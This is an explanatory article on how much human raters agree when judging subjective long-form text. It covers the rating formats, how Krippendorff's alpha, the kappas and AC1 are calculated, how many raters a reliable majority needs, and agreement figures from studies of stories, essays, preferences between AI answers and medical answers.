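# Disagreement between human raters of subjective long-form text, and how many raters a usable majority needs

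## What is being measured when several people rate the same text?

A story, an essay, a research report or a chatbot's answer has no answer key, so people who need to know how good it is often ask several readers to judge it. These readers are called *raters* (or annotators, coders or judges in some fields), and *inter-rater agreement is* the degree to which their judgements match. One rater is enough to count the words in an essay, because raters will nearly always agree on the count, but they often disagree about whether the essay is good. Whoever uses their ratings of quality therefore has to decide how many people to ask and how far to trust the result.

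An *item* is one thing to judge, either a single text or a pair of texts to compare. Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, hired experts in seven fields to choose between two long-form answers in each pair and explain their choices. One item concerned how a loudspeaker can vibrate at several frequencies at once. Answer B compared sound to colliding ocean waves. One physics expert chose answer A as more accurate, because ocean waves are transverse and sound waves are longitudinal. The other chose B because the comparison made the explanation easier to follow.

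The only two physics experts split, one vote each. Suppose a third reader picks B. B now wins 2 to 1, but what can we conclude about the two answers?

A 2 to 1 vote on a panel of three is weak evidence of the *population majority*, the answer that would win if everyone who might have served on the panel voted. If 80% of these people prefer B, a random panel will split 2 to 1 for B 38.4% of the time (there are three ways to place the dissenter, each with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2). If the population is evenly divided, the same split occurs 37.5% of the time. The vote therefore barely distinguishes a large majority for B from a tie. Even if 60% of the population prefers A, about 29% of panels will split 2 to 1 for B.

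The vote count also leaves out the experts' reasons. These two noticed different merits and weighted them differently, and a third vote would not change that. Xu and colleagues stress that such disagreement does not mean that one expert judged badly.

### Formats for collecting judgements

Raters can record a judgement in several formats. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 284 recent papers on computer-generated long-form text and noted which formats the researchers used.

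| Format | What the rater does | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no question | Accepts or rejects a text, or says whether it has some property | 26% |
| Pairwise comparison | Says which of two texts is better | 22% |
| Likert scale | Picks one of several ordered, worded options, such as "poor" to "excellent" | 22% |
| Numeric scale | Gives a number with no wording attached | 21% |
| Categorisation | Assigns a label, such as a type of error | 13% |
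| Ranking | Puts several texts in order | 3% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some papers used more than one format.

The rating format affects what counts as agreement. On a scale, two people can hold the same opinion and still give different scores. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, the most severe rater averaged 2.30 on a scale of 1 to 5 and the most generous averaged 3.65. Scores of 1 or 5 made up 10% of one rater's judgements and 81% of another's. Two such raters might rank every item in the same order but seldom give an item the same score.

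A pairwise comparison avoids this difficulty, since the rater only has to say which text is better, but it doesn't show whether the winner was excellent or just less bad. Some studies therefore collect both scores and comparisons. In *Command A* (2025), Cohere's technical report on a language model, annotators first scored each of two answers from 1 to 5, then chose one of five options ranging from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better".

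Raters can also compare more than two texts by ranking them. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) had experts award gold, silver and bronze medals to three machine-written research reports on the same question, with ties allowed. Each ranking yields three pairwise comparisons. This efficiency matters because judging one set of three reports took 45 to 50 minutes.

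### Turning several judgements into one

Someone usually has to reduce the ratings to a single score or label, most often by taking the mean, taking the majority, or having the raters talk until they agree on an answer. These methods can pick different winners. Suppose two readers each give text A a 4 and text B a 3, while a third gives A a 1 and B a 5. A wins the majority vote 2 to 1, but B has the higher mean, 3.67 to 3.00, because the mean also reflects how strongly the third reader felt (or how freely that reader uses the ends of the scale).

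Majorities also need a rule for ties, which can matter a great deal when the number of raters is even. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, reanalysed MultiPref, a collection of 10,461 comparisons between answers from six language models. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts had judged each pair. The two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of items, so for about half the collection the "expert majority" depended entirely on the tie-breaking rule. Jha applied several such rules to the same votes. The experts and the crowdworkers named opposite winners on 2.5% of items under one rule and on 29.8% under another.

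Discussion, by contrast, can remove disagreement from the data. In *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), two people independently coded how research papers described their raters. They then discussed their differences, and a third person decided whatever remained open. Before the discussion, their *raw agreement*, the share of rater pairs who gave an item the same label, was 79.2%. Their score on Krippendorff's alpha, a coefficient that discounts the agreement expected by chance, was 0.585. Afterwards, each item had one label. The discussion may well have corrected mistakes, and the team expected it to bring the labels closer to the truth. It may also have let the most confident person prevail. We cannot tell these possibilities apart from the final labels alone, and testing whether the outcome would repeat requires a new group to hold its own discussion.

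### Agreement, repeatability and correctness

People who ask whether a set of ratings is "reliable" may have any of three questions in mind.

People who collect several ratings of the same text may want to know whether individual raters agree. They can measure this with raw agreement or with the related *single-rater reliability*, which is how well one rater's judgements predict another's. In *Inter-Coder Agreement for CL*, a survey of agreement measures for computational linguistics, Artstein and Poesio describe the assumption behind this approach, which is that data are reliable if the coders demonstrably agree on the categories. The assumption is sensible where the finished data contain one person's label for each item, since a different person might have supplied a different label.

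Many users of ratings, however, never rely on one person's label. They use the mean or the majority of a panel, so they need to know whether a second panel would reach the same verdict. *Panel reliability* is how well the pooled judgement of *k* raters predicts that of another *k* raters from the same pool. Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, argue that researchers who pool ratings but report only how well individuals agree are using the wrong unit and so understate the reliability of their data. In the loudspeaker case, the two experts' disagreement does not show how often a new panel of three, or of thirty, would choose B.

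Neither kind of reliability establishes that the verdict is right. Artstein (2012), in *Agreement as a window to the process of corpus annotation*, defines reliability as the consistency of an instrument and validity as correctness relative to a desired standard. Artstein illustrates reliability with a mercury thermometer whose readings repeat to within 0.1°C and an infrared one whose readings vary by 0.4°C. The mercury thermometer is more reliable, but if its scale were printed two degrees too high, its readings would be just as consistent and every one would be wrong.

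The same can happen with readers. A panel of people who know no physics might unanimously choose the ocean waves, and later panels might do the same. Whether they chose correctly depends on what the rating is for. The editor of a physics textbook needs the accurate answer, while someone explaining loudspeakers to a ten-year-old may reasonably prefer the vivid one. *Validity* can be assessed only after someone has specified which quality the rating should measure, and an instruction to pick "the better answer" leaves each rater to decide that alone.

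### Verdicts on one text and verdicts on a system

How repeatable a verdict must be also depends on what it is about. A teacher marking an essay or an editor choosing a story needs an *item-level* verdict, which applies to that one text. A company comparing two language models needs a *system-level* verdict on which model writes better answers over many prompts, so it can tolerate much more error on each prompt.

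*Command A* scores models in a way that is typical of system-level work. Each model's score is its win rate against a fixed competitor over 800 samples, with a tie counting as half a win. About 65 annotators contribute to each evaluation. If the 800 outcomes are independent and ties are ignored, the standard error of the win rate is about 1.8 percentage points. A model that wins 55% of the time would therefore be clearly distinguishable from one that wins half the time, even if the individual verdicts were not very reliable.

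Hwang and colleagues compared an automated judge's scores for research reports with human experts' preferences, using a rank correlation on which 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. The correlation was 0.40 when they averaged over many reports to compare whole systems, and 0.25 on individual reports. When they included only cases where the experts agreed with each other, the correlations rose to 0.60 and 0.36. They concluded that overall preferences are a fair basis for judging systems but a poor one for judging single reports. Their study had only six systems, so the system-level figures are coarse.

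Jha found a wider gap in the 2,885 MultiPref items on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too, a restriction chosen to avoid tie-breaking. Experts and crowdworkers chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these items, but the two groups' labels ranked the six models in the same order because disagreements in one model's favour largely offset disagreements against it.

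The order survived partly by luck, so it may not survive every time. Of the five gaps in win rate between neighbouring models, one was 11.1 percentage points and the other four were under 3. Jha estimates that two models less than about 4.3 points apart have at least a 5% chance of trading places when the raters change, and that the closest pair, 0.8 points apart, had a 38% chance. If models were evenly spaced over the same range, Jha estimates that switching from one group of raters to the other would displace at least one model in 28% of six-model rankings and 86% of ten-model rankings. Averaging over many items makes a verdict on systems steadier, but two systems of nearly equal quality can still change places.

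### What researchers usually do

Mei and colleagues hand-coded 284 papers from major natural language processing conferences in 2024 and 2025. They gave a paper credit for reporting any information on a point, even if it was insufficient. Of these papers, 23% did not state the number of raters. Among the rest, the median was three, which was also the most common number, followed by two. The number of texts or other samples judged ranged from 10 to 23,040, with a median of 170.

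Of the papers with more than one rater, 51% reported a measure of agreement. In the rest, readers cannot tell whether the raters nearly always agreed or agreed no more often than chance. Only about 30% of papers explained how disagreement was handled. Of these, 38% used majority vote, 24% averaging and 17% consensus. The majority-vote group amounts to only 31 of the 284 papers, and what most of the others did is unknown. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found similar gaps in a larger audit, which used a language model to extract details of 2,667 rating tasks from 1,603 papers. Papers usually stated how raters were recruited (90.4%) but seldom whether they were trained (18.7%). Reporting was poorer when the ratings were used to evaluate a model than when they were used to build a dataset.

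None of the papers in Mei and colleagues' sample used a *power analysis* to decide how much data to collect. A power analysis calculates in advance how likely a study is to detect a difference of a given size. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with two dialogue systems, A and B, where 65% of all people prefer B. The researcher simulates thousands of panels of a chosen size from that population and runs a significance test on each, to check whether its votes are too lopsided to attribute to chance if opinion were evenly split. The share of panels that pass is the study's power, and the usual minimum is 80%. With 100 people, the power is above 80%. With 25 people, it is about 30%, so a team that asked 25 people would usually miss the preference. If the team did detect it, they would tend to overestimate its size.

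Three raters judging a single pair of texts cannot produce a statistically significant result at the usual 5% threshold, because even a unanimous vote comes up one time in four when opinion is evenly divided. Studies with three raters therefore need many items, and they often have too few. Card and colleagues examined papers from a 2019 conference and found that 57% of the experiments had collected three ratings per item and 69% had used 100 items or fewer. In their simulations, with the variation typical of most datasets they examined, three raters and 100 items gave adequate power only if the two systems differed by about a fifth of the rating scale. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) reports that, for machine-written summaries, the usual 50 to 100 texts also give adequate power only when the difference between systems is large.

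The calculation is not especially hard. For *Judge the Judges* (2019), a study of computer-generated product reviews, the researchers calculated that they needed at least 111 reviews from each generator, and they used 150. Most teams appear to settle on three raters because other teams do.

Two readers may agree barely more often than chance even when the population has a clear favourite. If 60% of readers prefer B, two picked at random will agree 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), compared with 50% for two coin flips. A large enough poll would still find the preference for B, but a team that saw only the 52% might decide that the readers' opinions are worthless and hesitate to pay for more readers.

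## How is chance-corrected agreement calculated, and why can it be low when raters mostly agree?

Two people who label texts "good" or "bad" without reading them can still agree often. If each says "good" at random 95% of the time, they will agree on about 90.5% of the texts (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05). Artstein and Poesio use these proportions to show that a raw agreement of 90% can be worse than chance. Statisticians have proposed dozens of coefficients that correct for chance agreement. Krippendorff's alpha is the most flexible of the common ones because it works with any number of raters, with missing data, and with both labels and scores.

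### The formula for alpha

Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, gives the general form:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the *observed disagreement*, the average distance between two ratings of the same text. Dₑ is the *expected disagreement*, the average distance between two ratings drawn at random from all ratings, regardless of text. If raters agree perfectly, Dₒ is 0 and alpha is 1. Alpha is 0 if ratings of the same text differ, on average, as much as randomly drawn ratings do, and below 0 if they differ more.

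For plain labels, the distance is 0 when two labels match and 1 when they don't. In Krippendorff's smallest example, Meg and Owen each label ten items 0 or 1 and match on six, so Dₒ is 0.4. Their 20 labels consist of 14 zeros and 6 ones. Those labels can form 190 different pairs, and 84 of them (14 × 6) contain a zero and a one, so Dₑ is 84/190, or 0.442. Alpha is 1 − 0.4/0.442 = 0.095. It is low because Meg and Owen agreed on 60% of the items, only slightly more than the roughly 56% expected if their labels were shuffled.

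With more than two raters, the calculation compares every pair of ratings within each text, so it excludes any text with only one rating.

The distance function depends on the kind of scale:

- On a *nominal* scale, where the categories have no order, every mismatch counts as 1.
- On an *interval* scale, where the steps are equal, the distance is the squared difference. A 1 against a 4 therefore counts nine times as much as a 1 against a 2.
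- On an *ordinal* scale, the categories have an order but the steps may be unequal. The distance depends on how many ratings lie between two categories. Add up the ratings in every category from one to the other, count the two end categories at half, and square the total. If raters used the lowest three categories 9, 13 and 10 times, the lowest and the middle are 11 apart (121 when squared), while the lowest and the third are 22.5 apart (506 when squared).

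The choice of how to weight mismatches can change alpha a great deal. In an example from *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007), five observers judged whether each of 40 newspaper articles about an election portrayed the challenger as a sure loser (0), somewhat competitive (1), competitive (2) or a likely winner (3). About 63% of the paired ratings matched, and another 35% were one step apart. Alpha is 0.48 if we count every mismatch equally and 0.76 if we use the ordinal distance, which penalises near misses lightly.

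A published alpha is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers name the distance function, and many choose an unsuitable one. In *Agreement is overrated*, Amidei, Piwek and Willis (2019) reviewed 135 papers that evaluated computer-generated text. Only 24 reported agreement, and nine of those used a coefficient that did not suit the data, such as one meant for unordered categories applied to interval-scale scores.

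### Three results with 90% agreement

Suppose two raters label ten texts "good" or "bad" and disagree about one. Raw agreement is 90%, but alpha can range from 0 to 0.81, depending on how the other nine texts split between the two labels.

| Both say "good" | Both say "bad" | Split | All "good" and "bad" labels | Dₒ | Dₑ | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 11 and 9 | 0.10 | 99/190 = 0.52 | 0.81 |
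| 8 | 1 | 1 | 17 and 3 | 0.10 | 51/190 = 0.27 | 0.63 |
| 9 | 0 | 1 | 19 and 1 | 0.10 | 19/190 = 0.10 | 0 |

The observed disagreement is the same in every row, so alpha falls only because the expected disagreement falls. As the labels become more lopsided, two labels drawn at random from the full set are more likely to match, which leaves less room for the raters to do better than chance.

The raters in the last row cannot do better than chance. Only one of their 20 labels is "bad", so any shuffle will pair it with a "good". Every shuffle therefore gives nine matches and one mismatch, the same as the raters' actual result. Meg and Owen matched on only six of ten items but have a higher alpha than this pair.

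The last pair, whose alpha is 0, may well be careful readers who were given ten good texts. But their labels contain no sign that they can tell a good text from a bad one, because the only text that either rater called bad is one that the other liked. Their 90% agreement gives some reassurance to an editor who wants to know whether the batch is generally acceptable, but it is of very little use to one who has to drop the weakest text.

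Chance-corrected agreement on scores also falls when texts are of similar quality. Suppose raters mark essays on a five-point scale, and different raters' scores for the same essay have a variance of 0.5. If the essays differ widely, so that their average scores have a variance of 2, interval alpha is about 2/(2 + 0.5) = 0.80. If the same raters mark only a shortlist of the best essays, whose average scores have a variance of 0.25, alpha drops to 0.25/(0.25 + 0.5) = 0.33. The raters are as consistent as before, but the differences between essays are now smaller than the differences between raters' scores for the same essay. This effect, called *restriction of range*, is a particular danger when someone filters texts for quality before rating.

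For *REDACTIONBENCH*, Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues (2026) asked 85 people to black out sensitive information in documents. Participants redacted passages that were sensitive in any setting, such as passwords, 89% of the time, and passages whose sensitivity depended on context 48% of the time.

| Material | Pairwise disagreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Always sensitive | 0.18 | 0.07 |
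| Sensitive in some contexts | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Ordinary text between them | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Everything together | – | 0.54 |

People disagreed much less about the always-sensitive passages than about the contextual ones, but alpha was far lower for the always-sensitive passages. Brynjólfsson and colleagues attribute this to the skewed labels. The bottom row supports their explanation, because alpha is higher for all the material together than for any of its parts. Participants could easily tell a password from ordinary prose, but there was hardly anything to distinguish among the passwords.

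### How the coding of choices changes alpha

For pairwise comparisons, alpha also depends on what the researcher records. Suppose every pair contains one story by author type A and one by type B, and 70% of readers prefer the type A story in every pair. Two randomly chosen readers will agree 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

If the researcher records each choice as "A" or "B", 70% of all choices are A. Two choices drawn at random from the whole set also match 58% of the time. Dₒ and Dₑ are both 0.42, so alpha is 0.

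Another researcher records the same choices as "left" or "right". A coin toss decided which story in each pair went on the left, and all readers saw the pair in that arrangement. About half of the recorded choices are now "left", so Dₑ is 0.5. Dₒ is still 0.42, and alpha is 1 − 0.42/0.5 = 0.16.

Nobody changed their mind between these two calculations. Under the first coding every pair looks alike, with 70% of readers choosing A, so there are no differences between items for the raters to detect. Under the second coding the pairs do differ, since "left" usually wins when A is on the left and usually loses when A is on the right. (If each reader saw an independently shuffled arrangement, "left" would mean different stories to different readers, and alpha would be 0 under this coding too.)

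The two codings differ most when all readers prefer A every time. Left/right coding then gives an alpha of 1, while coding by author type gives 0/0, which is undefined, because every rating is the same.

Alpha can also be higher when there is no overall favourite. Suppose 70% of readers prefer author type A in half the pairs and 70% prefer type B in the other half. Alpha coded by author type then rises from 0 to 0.16, because the pairs differ from each other and readers partly agree on how. Alpha measures how well raters tell items apart, not how strong a preference is, so an alpha of 0 is compatible with a majority for A that large panels would find repeatedly.

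For the same reason, anyone comparing alphas from two preference studies should first check that both coded the choices in the same way.

### Kappa and the intraclass correlation

Many studies report a kappa instead. The kappas start from agreement rather than disagreement:

κ = (Aₒ − Aₑ) / (1 − Aₑ)

Here Aₒ is the observed agreement and Aₑ is the agreement expected by chance. This is the same idea as alpha, since 1 − Aₒ is the observed disagreement for plain labels. The versions differ in how they calculate Aₑ.

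*Cohen's kappa*, for two raters, estimates chance agreement from each rater's own label frequencies. *Scott's pi*, an older coefficient, pools the two raters' labels. Artstein and Poesio apply both to 100 sentences on which two people agreed 70% of the time and get a kappa of 0.348 and a pi of 0.341, so the choice often makes little difference. *Fleiss' kappa* extends the calculation to more raters. Despite its name, it generalises Scott's pi, not Cohen's kappa, because it pools the labels.

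Krippendorff's alpha for plain labels is closely related to Scott's pi and Fleiss' kappa. With two raters and n items, it exceeds Scott's pi by (1 − π)/2n, where π is the value of Scott's pi. The difference is about 0.05 when π is 0 and there are ten items, and it soon becomes negligible as items are added. *Do Not Force Agreement* (Feng and Zhao, 2016) credits this correction to the statistician Kilem Gwet. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to these measures, says that alpha for two raters is equivalent to Cohen's kappa. This is nearly true when the two raters use each label equally often, but otherwise alpha and Cohen's kappa can diverge.

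For example, suppose two raters agree that three texts are good and three are bad, but disagree on four others. If each rater calls two of those four good, Cohen's kappa is 0.20. If one rater calls all four good and the other calls all four bad, Cohen's kappa rises to 0.31, although the raters now disagree about how many texts are good as well as which ones. Krippendorff's alpha is 0.24 in both cases. Hayes and Krippendorff object to Cohen's kappa because it can be higher when raters use the labels at different rates than when they use them at the same rates.

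The *intraclass correlation* (ICC), the usual choice for numerical scores, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between items. The article *krippendorffsalpha*, about a software package of that name, shows how the ICC is related to alpha. The average squared difference between pairs of scores is twice their variance, so with the interval distance, Dₒ is proportional to the variance within items and Dₑ to the variance of all scores. Alpha is 1 minus Dₒ/Dₑ, which, apart from small-sample corrections, is the simplest form of the ICC. This form assumes that each item has its own random set of raters.

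James lists several other forms of the ICC. The "absolute agreement" form counts it as error when one rater is consistently harsher than another, while the "consistency" form does not. Each form has a single-rater version and an average version. The average version estimates the panel's reliability and is higher whenever the single-rater figure is between 0 and 1. If a paper reports only "ICC = 0.75", the figure could be from either version.

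### Where the cut-offs come from

Researchers commonly judge these coefficients by one of two scales. Amidei and colleagues trace the stricter one to a 1980 textbook by Krippendorff. Under that scale, researchers should discard data if the coefficient is below 0.67, draw only tentative conclusions if it is between 0.67 and 0.80, and rely on the data if it is 0.80 or higher. The other scale comes from a 1977 article by Landis and Koch, who called values up to 0.20 "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial" and above that "almost perfect". A coefficient of 0.65 is therefore "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale but low enough to discard the data on Krippendorff's.

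Both scales are conventions, and no calculation shows that conclusions become safe at 0.80. Landis and Koch described their divisions as arbitrary, and Krippendorff advises setting the minimum according to how serious the consequences of a wrong conclusion would be. James also cites a proposal to drop universal cut-offs and instead compare a study's agreement with that of a replication.

The raw agreement needed to reach a fixed cut-off also depends on how common each label is. An alpha of 0.80 requires 90% raw agreement if "good" and "bad" are equally common, but about 98% if 95% of the labels are "good".

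The alpha cut-offs of 0.667 and 0.80 are very hard to meet for preferences. With left/right coding and the same level of support for the favourite in every pair, alpha is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of readers who prefer the favourite. About 91% of readers must favour the same text in each pair for alpha to reach 0.667, and about 95% for it to reach 0.80. Few people would expect 95% of readers to agree on which of two competent stories is better. The cut-offs are a poor test of whether readers share a preference because they come largely from content analysis, where trained coders follow written instructions to sort material into defined categories, and a coder who disagrees with the others has probably made a mistake.

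### Small samples

Alpha can be very imprecise when calculated from only a few texts. In the middle row of the earlier table, both raters call eight texts good and one bad, and they split on the tenth. If one rater had called the agreed "bad" text good, alpha would have fallen from 0.63 to −0.06.

Gwet (2015), in *On Krippendorff's Alpha Coefficient*, calculated confidence intervals for one of Krippendorff's own examples, in which four observers sorted 12 items into five categories. Alpha was 0.74, with a 95% interval from 0.42 to 1. That interval accounts only for the random selection of items. When the question is what other readers would think, the observers are usually a sample from a larger pool too. Accounting for both widens the interval to between 0.31 and 1, so the data are compatible with anything from poor to perfect agreement.

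Larger studies estimate alpha more precisely. For the 40 newspaper articles, Hayes and Krippendorff measured the uncertainty by *bootstrapping*, or repeatedly drawing random samples from the data and recalculating alpha each time. The 95% interval around 0.76 ran from 0.71 to 0.81. They also estimated the chance that the true alpha fell below a chosen standard, which was about 1% for a standard of 0.70 and 95% for 0.80.

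The interval may be too narrow because it was calculated by resampling individual pairs of ratings, and pairs from the same article are not independent. It also does not account for the choice of observers. Still, such an interval is much more informative than a coefficient with only a label like "substantial".

### The dispute over chance correction

Should 90% agreement ever produce a coefficient of 0? Methodologists have argued about this for decades, and at times heatedly.

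The need for the correction is clearest when one label is rare. Artstein describes a search for mentions of renamed genes in a text of about 19,000 words and symbols, of which only about 200 were relevant. If two people each marked 200 with no overlap, they would still agree on 98% of the text. Alpha would be slightly below 0, which seems right because they found none of the same items.

Critics reply that the correction assumes people judge in an implausible way. Zhao, Liu and Deng (2016), in *Assumptions behind Intercoder Reliability Indices*, examined 22 coefficients and identified 24 assumptions behind them, along with 13 "paradoxes" that follow, the best known being high agreement with a low coefficient. Feng and Zhao report that, in an experiment and a simulation, alpha's estimate of chance agreement fell as the task became harder. If it measured guessing, it should have risen, since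 people guess more when they are unsure. They conclude that it mostly measures how skewed the labels are. *Liberal-Conservative Hierachies of Reliability Estimators* (2024) reports from a controlled experiment and simulations that alpha and Cohen's kappa both approximated true reliability poorly.

Gwet's alternative, AC1, starts from the assumption that only some ratings are guesses. With two categories, if a share π of all labels are "good", Gwet estimates the likelihood of guessing as 4π(1 − π), which is 1 when the labels are evenly split and close to 0 when nearly all are the same. A guess matches another rater's label half the time, so the expected agreement is 2π(1 − π). It shrinks as the labels become more lopsided, whereas the expected agreement in alpha and the kappas grows. The effect on the three results with 90% agreement is dramatic:

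| Coefficient | 5 good, 4 bad, 1 split | 8 good, 1 bad, 1 split | 9 good, 0 bad, 1 split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0 |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.80 | 0.61 | −0.05 |
| AC1 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.89 |

AC1 avoids the paradox, but it can be high even when raters agree on none of the positive cases. It is about 0.98 for the two people who found no renamed gene in common. Its estimate of guessing is also questionable, because it is highest when the labels are evenly split, and careful raters will produce an even split whenever half the texts are good and half are bad. AC1 also still depends on how we code the choices. Where 70% of readers prefer author type A, it is about 0.28 if we code the choices by author type and 0.16 if we code them by position.

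Krippendorff has replied to the critics several times. According to Feng and Zhao, Krippendorff defined reliability in one reply as the ability to rely on data, regardless of what produced them, and stressed that it can't be estimated unless the data vary enough. On this view, a low alpha is not a paradox when most labels fall in one category, because such data contain little evidence that the raters can distinguish anything. In another reply, quoted in the critics' rejoinder *We Agreed to Measure Agreement*, Krippendorff blamed most of the paradoxes on "strange, almost conspiratorial uses of language". The critics respond that Krippendorff changed the definition of reliability, having earlier described alpha as a measure of agreement among observers. They also say that the paradox persists in data with enough variation to pass Krippendorff's own test.

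The critics have a point about the word "chance", because Dₑ measures how varied the ratings are as a whole, not how often raters guessed. Alpha is still useful to someone choosing between texts, who needs ratings that separate them, and it addresses that need more directly than AC1 does. Raw agreement shows more plainly how often two readers would give a text the same label. Researchers can serve both purposes by reporting raw agreement and the count of each label next to alpha, which adds one line.

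### Correlation as a supplement

Amidei and colleagues also object to agreement coefficients, because two people can hold different but equally valid opinions about whether a text is fluent or useful. Under the 0.67 standard, most of the evaluations they reviewed would have to be discarded, and they doubt that this is the right conclusion. In their pilot study of computer-generated questions, some disagreement remained even after they repeatedly revised the instructions. They propose reporting a correlation coefficient alongside agreement, to show whether raters who disagree still differ in a consistent way.

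Suppose one rater gives three texts scores of 1, 2 and 3, and a more generous rater gives them 3, 4 and 5. The correlation is 1, since both raters put the texts in the same order with the same gaps. Interval alpha is 0, because the average squared difference between two scores for the same text is as large as that between any two of the six scores.

Krippendorff's textbook rejects correlation as a measure of agreement, because correlation shows how well one rater's scores predict another's along a straight line, while agreement requires the scores to be equal. If one rater always gives two points more than the other, the ranking of the texts is unaffected as long as both raters score every text. But if each text goes to a different rater, a text can rank higher merely because its rater was generous, and a low alpha correctly reflects that problem.

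Correlation is therefore a useful supplement when raters differ in severity, but it does not correct for restricted range. If the raters who marked the class essays were all equally severe, the correlation between any two of them would be about 0.80 for the whole class and 0.33 for the shortlist, the same as alpha.

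## How much do raters of long texts agree in practice?

Researchers report agreement as a percentage, an alpha, a kappa or an intraclass correlation, so 70% in one study and 0.40 in another may describe the same amount of agreement. These figures are easiest to compare when each is converted to the chance-corrected agreement between two individual raters. Two conversions cover most cases, at least roughly.

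When raters choose between two options and each option gets about half the votes, two votes drawn at random differ half the time. Chance-corrected agreement is then 1 − (1 − A)/0.5, or 2A − 1, where A is raw agreement. A raw agreement of 70% becomes 0.40, and 60% becomes 0.20. If one option is more popular than the other, the coefficient is lower for the same raw agreement, so 2A − 1 is the maximum.

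The other conversion is for intraclass correlations that describe the reliability of a panel's average score. If a panel of k raters has a reliability of R, the reliability of one rater is R/(k − (k − 1)R), provided the raters' errors are independent. For example, a reliability of 0.40 for a panel of three becomes 0.40/(3 − 0.80), or 0.18, for one rater.

### Fiction

Shetty, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Wrote the Book?*, asked ten volunteers from their university to assess ten AI-written books, some of them non-fiction. Books in the collection average 49,000 words, so the volunteers judged five sampled passages from each book and then the book overall. They rated qualities such as coherence, engagement and surprise on 5-point scales. Agreement between the volunteers, measured by alpha, was 0.17.

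Shetty and colleagues also report that 70% of ratings were within one point of each other, and conclude that most disagreements were minor. But the average score for each quality was between 3.3 and 4.4, and raters who picked 3, 4 or 5 at random would be within one point of each other 78% of the time.

Agreement is similar for stories much shorter than a book. *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (Liu, Muston and colleagues, 2026) cites agreement figures for HANNA, a collection of rated stories that Chhun and colleagues published in 2022. Panels of three raters had an average intraclass correlation of 0.40 across six criteria, from 0.28 for surprise to 0.56 for complexity. The equivalent figures for a single rater average 0.18 and range from 0.11 to 0.30.

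In their own study, Liu and colleagues had three annotators rate 200 retellings of very short stories in which one event had changed. Reliability for the panel of three ranged from 0.36 for whether a story was logical to 0.67 for whether its events were rationally connected, or about 0.16 to 0.40 for a single rater. In one story, Evan goes to buy a bicycle, finds he has forgotten his money and looks for something else he can afford. Two annotators gave this the top mark for logic, one of them assuming that Evan still had his everyday cash. The third gave it the bottom mark because Evan had no money and so couldn't afford anything.

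Shetty and colleagues attribute their low alpha partly to the length of the books. Length may have contributed, but on some criteria, readers of stories only a few sentences long did not agree much better.

### Student essays

Agreement is far higher in *ICLE++* (Li and Ng, 2024), a collection of 1,006 persuasive essays by university students learning English. Two graders marked each essay from 1 to 4 in half-point steps, on ten traits and then on overall quality. Alpha ranged from 0.60 (coherence) to 0.67 (cohesion) for the traits and was 0.76 for overall quality.

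The graders gave the same overall score to only 59% of the essays. In a two-way choice, a raw agreement of 59% would give a coefficient of at most 0.18. But this scale had seven steps, and the graders' scores differed by half a point on 36% of essays and by more than that on only 5%. A coefficient that penalises small differences lightly can therefore be higher.

The choice of graders probably helps explain the high figure. More than 30 undergraduates applied, attended a training session with a writing instructor and marked sample essays. Li and Ng hired the six whose scores were most consistent with the expected ones. The alphas therefore show how well people can agree after training and selection for agreement, and a random group of students would presumably do worse. The spread of the essays does not explain the high figure, since 90% of the final overall scores were between 2.5 and 3.5.

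### Preferences between AI answers

Companies train language models partly on datasets of people's choices between pairs of answers, and these datasets are a large source of agreement figures. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) cites raw agreement of 73% to 77% for summaries and 63% for a dataset of helpful and harmless answers, both from early work on training with human feedback. *TaP* (Jin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives 60% to 75% as the usual range in earlier work.

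Jin and colleagues found slightly higher agreement than that. Three doctoral students judged 300 pairs of Chinese-language answers and could choose either answer or a tie. Any two students agreed on between 77% and 80% of the items. Agreement may have been high because the students had similar backgrounds and because many of the pairs were easy to judge, as the answers came from 65 models that ranged from very small to very large. Agreement was much lower in the MultiPref data that Jha reanalysed, where two screened experts gave the same verdict only about half the time.

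Broukhim and colleagues asked for scores as well as choices. They recruited 53 people online to rate AI answers to 100 prompts on a slider from 1 ("terrible") to 100 ("perfect"), with the number hidden. About nine people rated each answer. The intraclass correlation was 0.24 for one rater and 0.74 for the average of the panel. Reporting only the 0.74 would make these raters look almost as consistent as the essay graders.

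In the same study, alpha was 0.03 for choices between the answers. This figure doesn't show how well people agreed, because the researchers coded choices by the order in which the answers were presented, and that order varied between participants.

### Medical answers

Hosseini, Sin and colleagues (2024), in *A Benchmark for Long-Form Medical Question Answering*, had doctors compare pairs of AI answers to 400 health questions from the public. The prompts asked for at most three sentences, so the answers were short for a study of long-form text. Two doctors judged every pair. For each criterion, they could choose answer A, answer B, "tie" (equally good) or "neither" (equally bad).

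The questions came in four batches of 100, with a different pair of models compared in each. The figures below are averages over the four batches, and Cohen's kappa is calculated from those averages.

| Criterion | Raw agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 41.8% | 32.0% | 0.14 |
| Harmfulness | 64.8% | 59.3% | 0.13 |
| Helpfulness | 33.0% | 24.5% | 0.11 |
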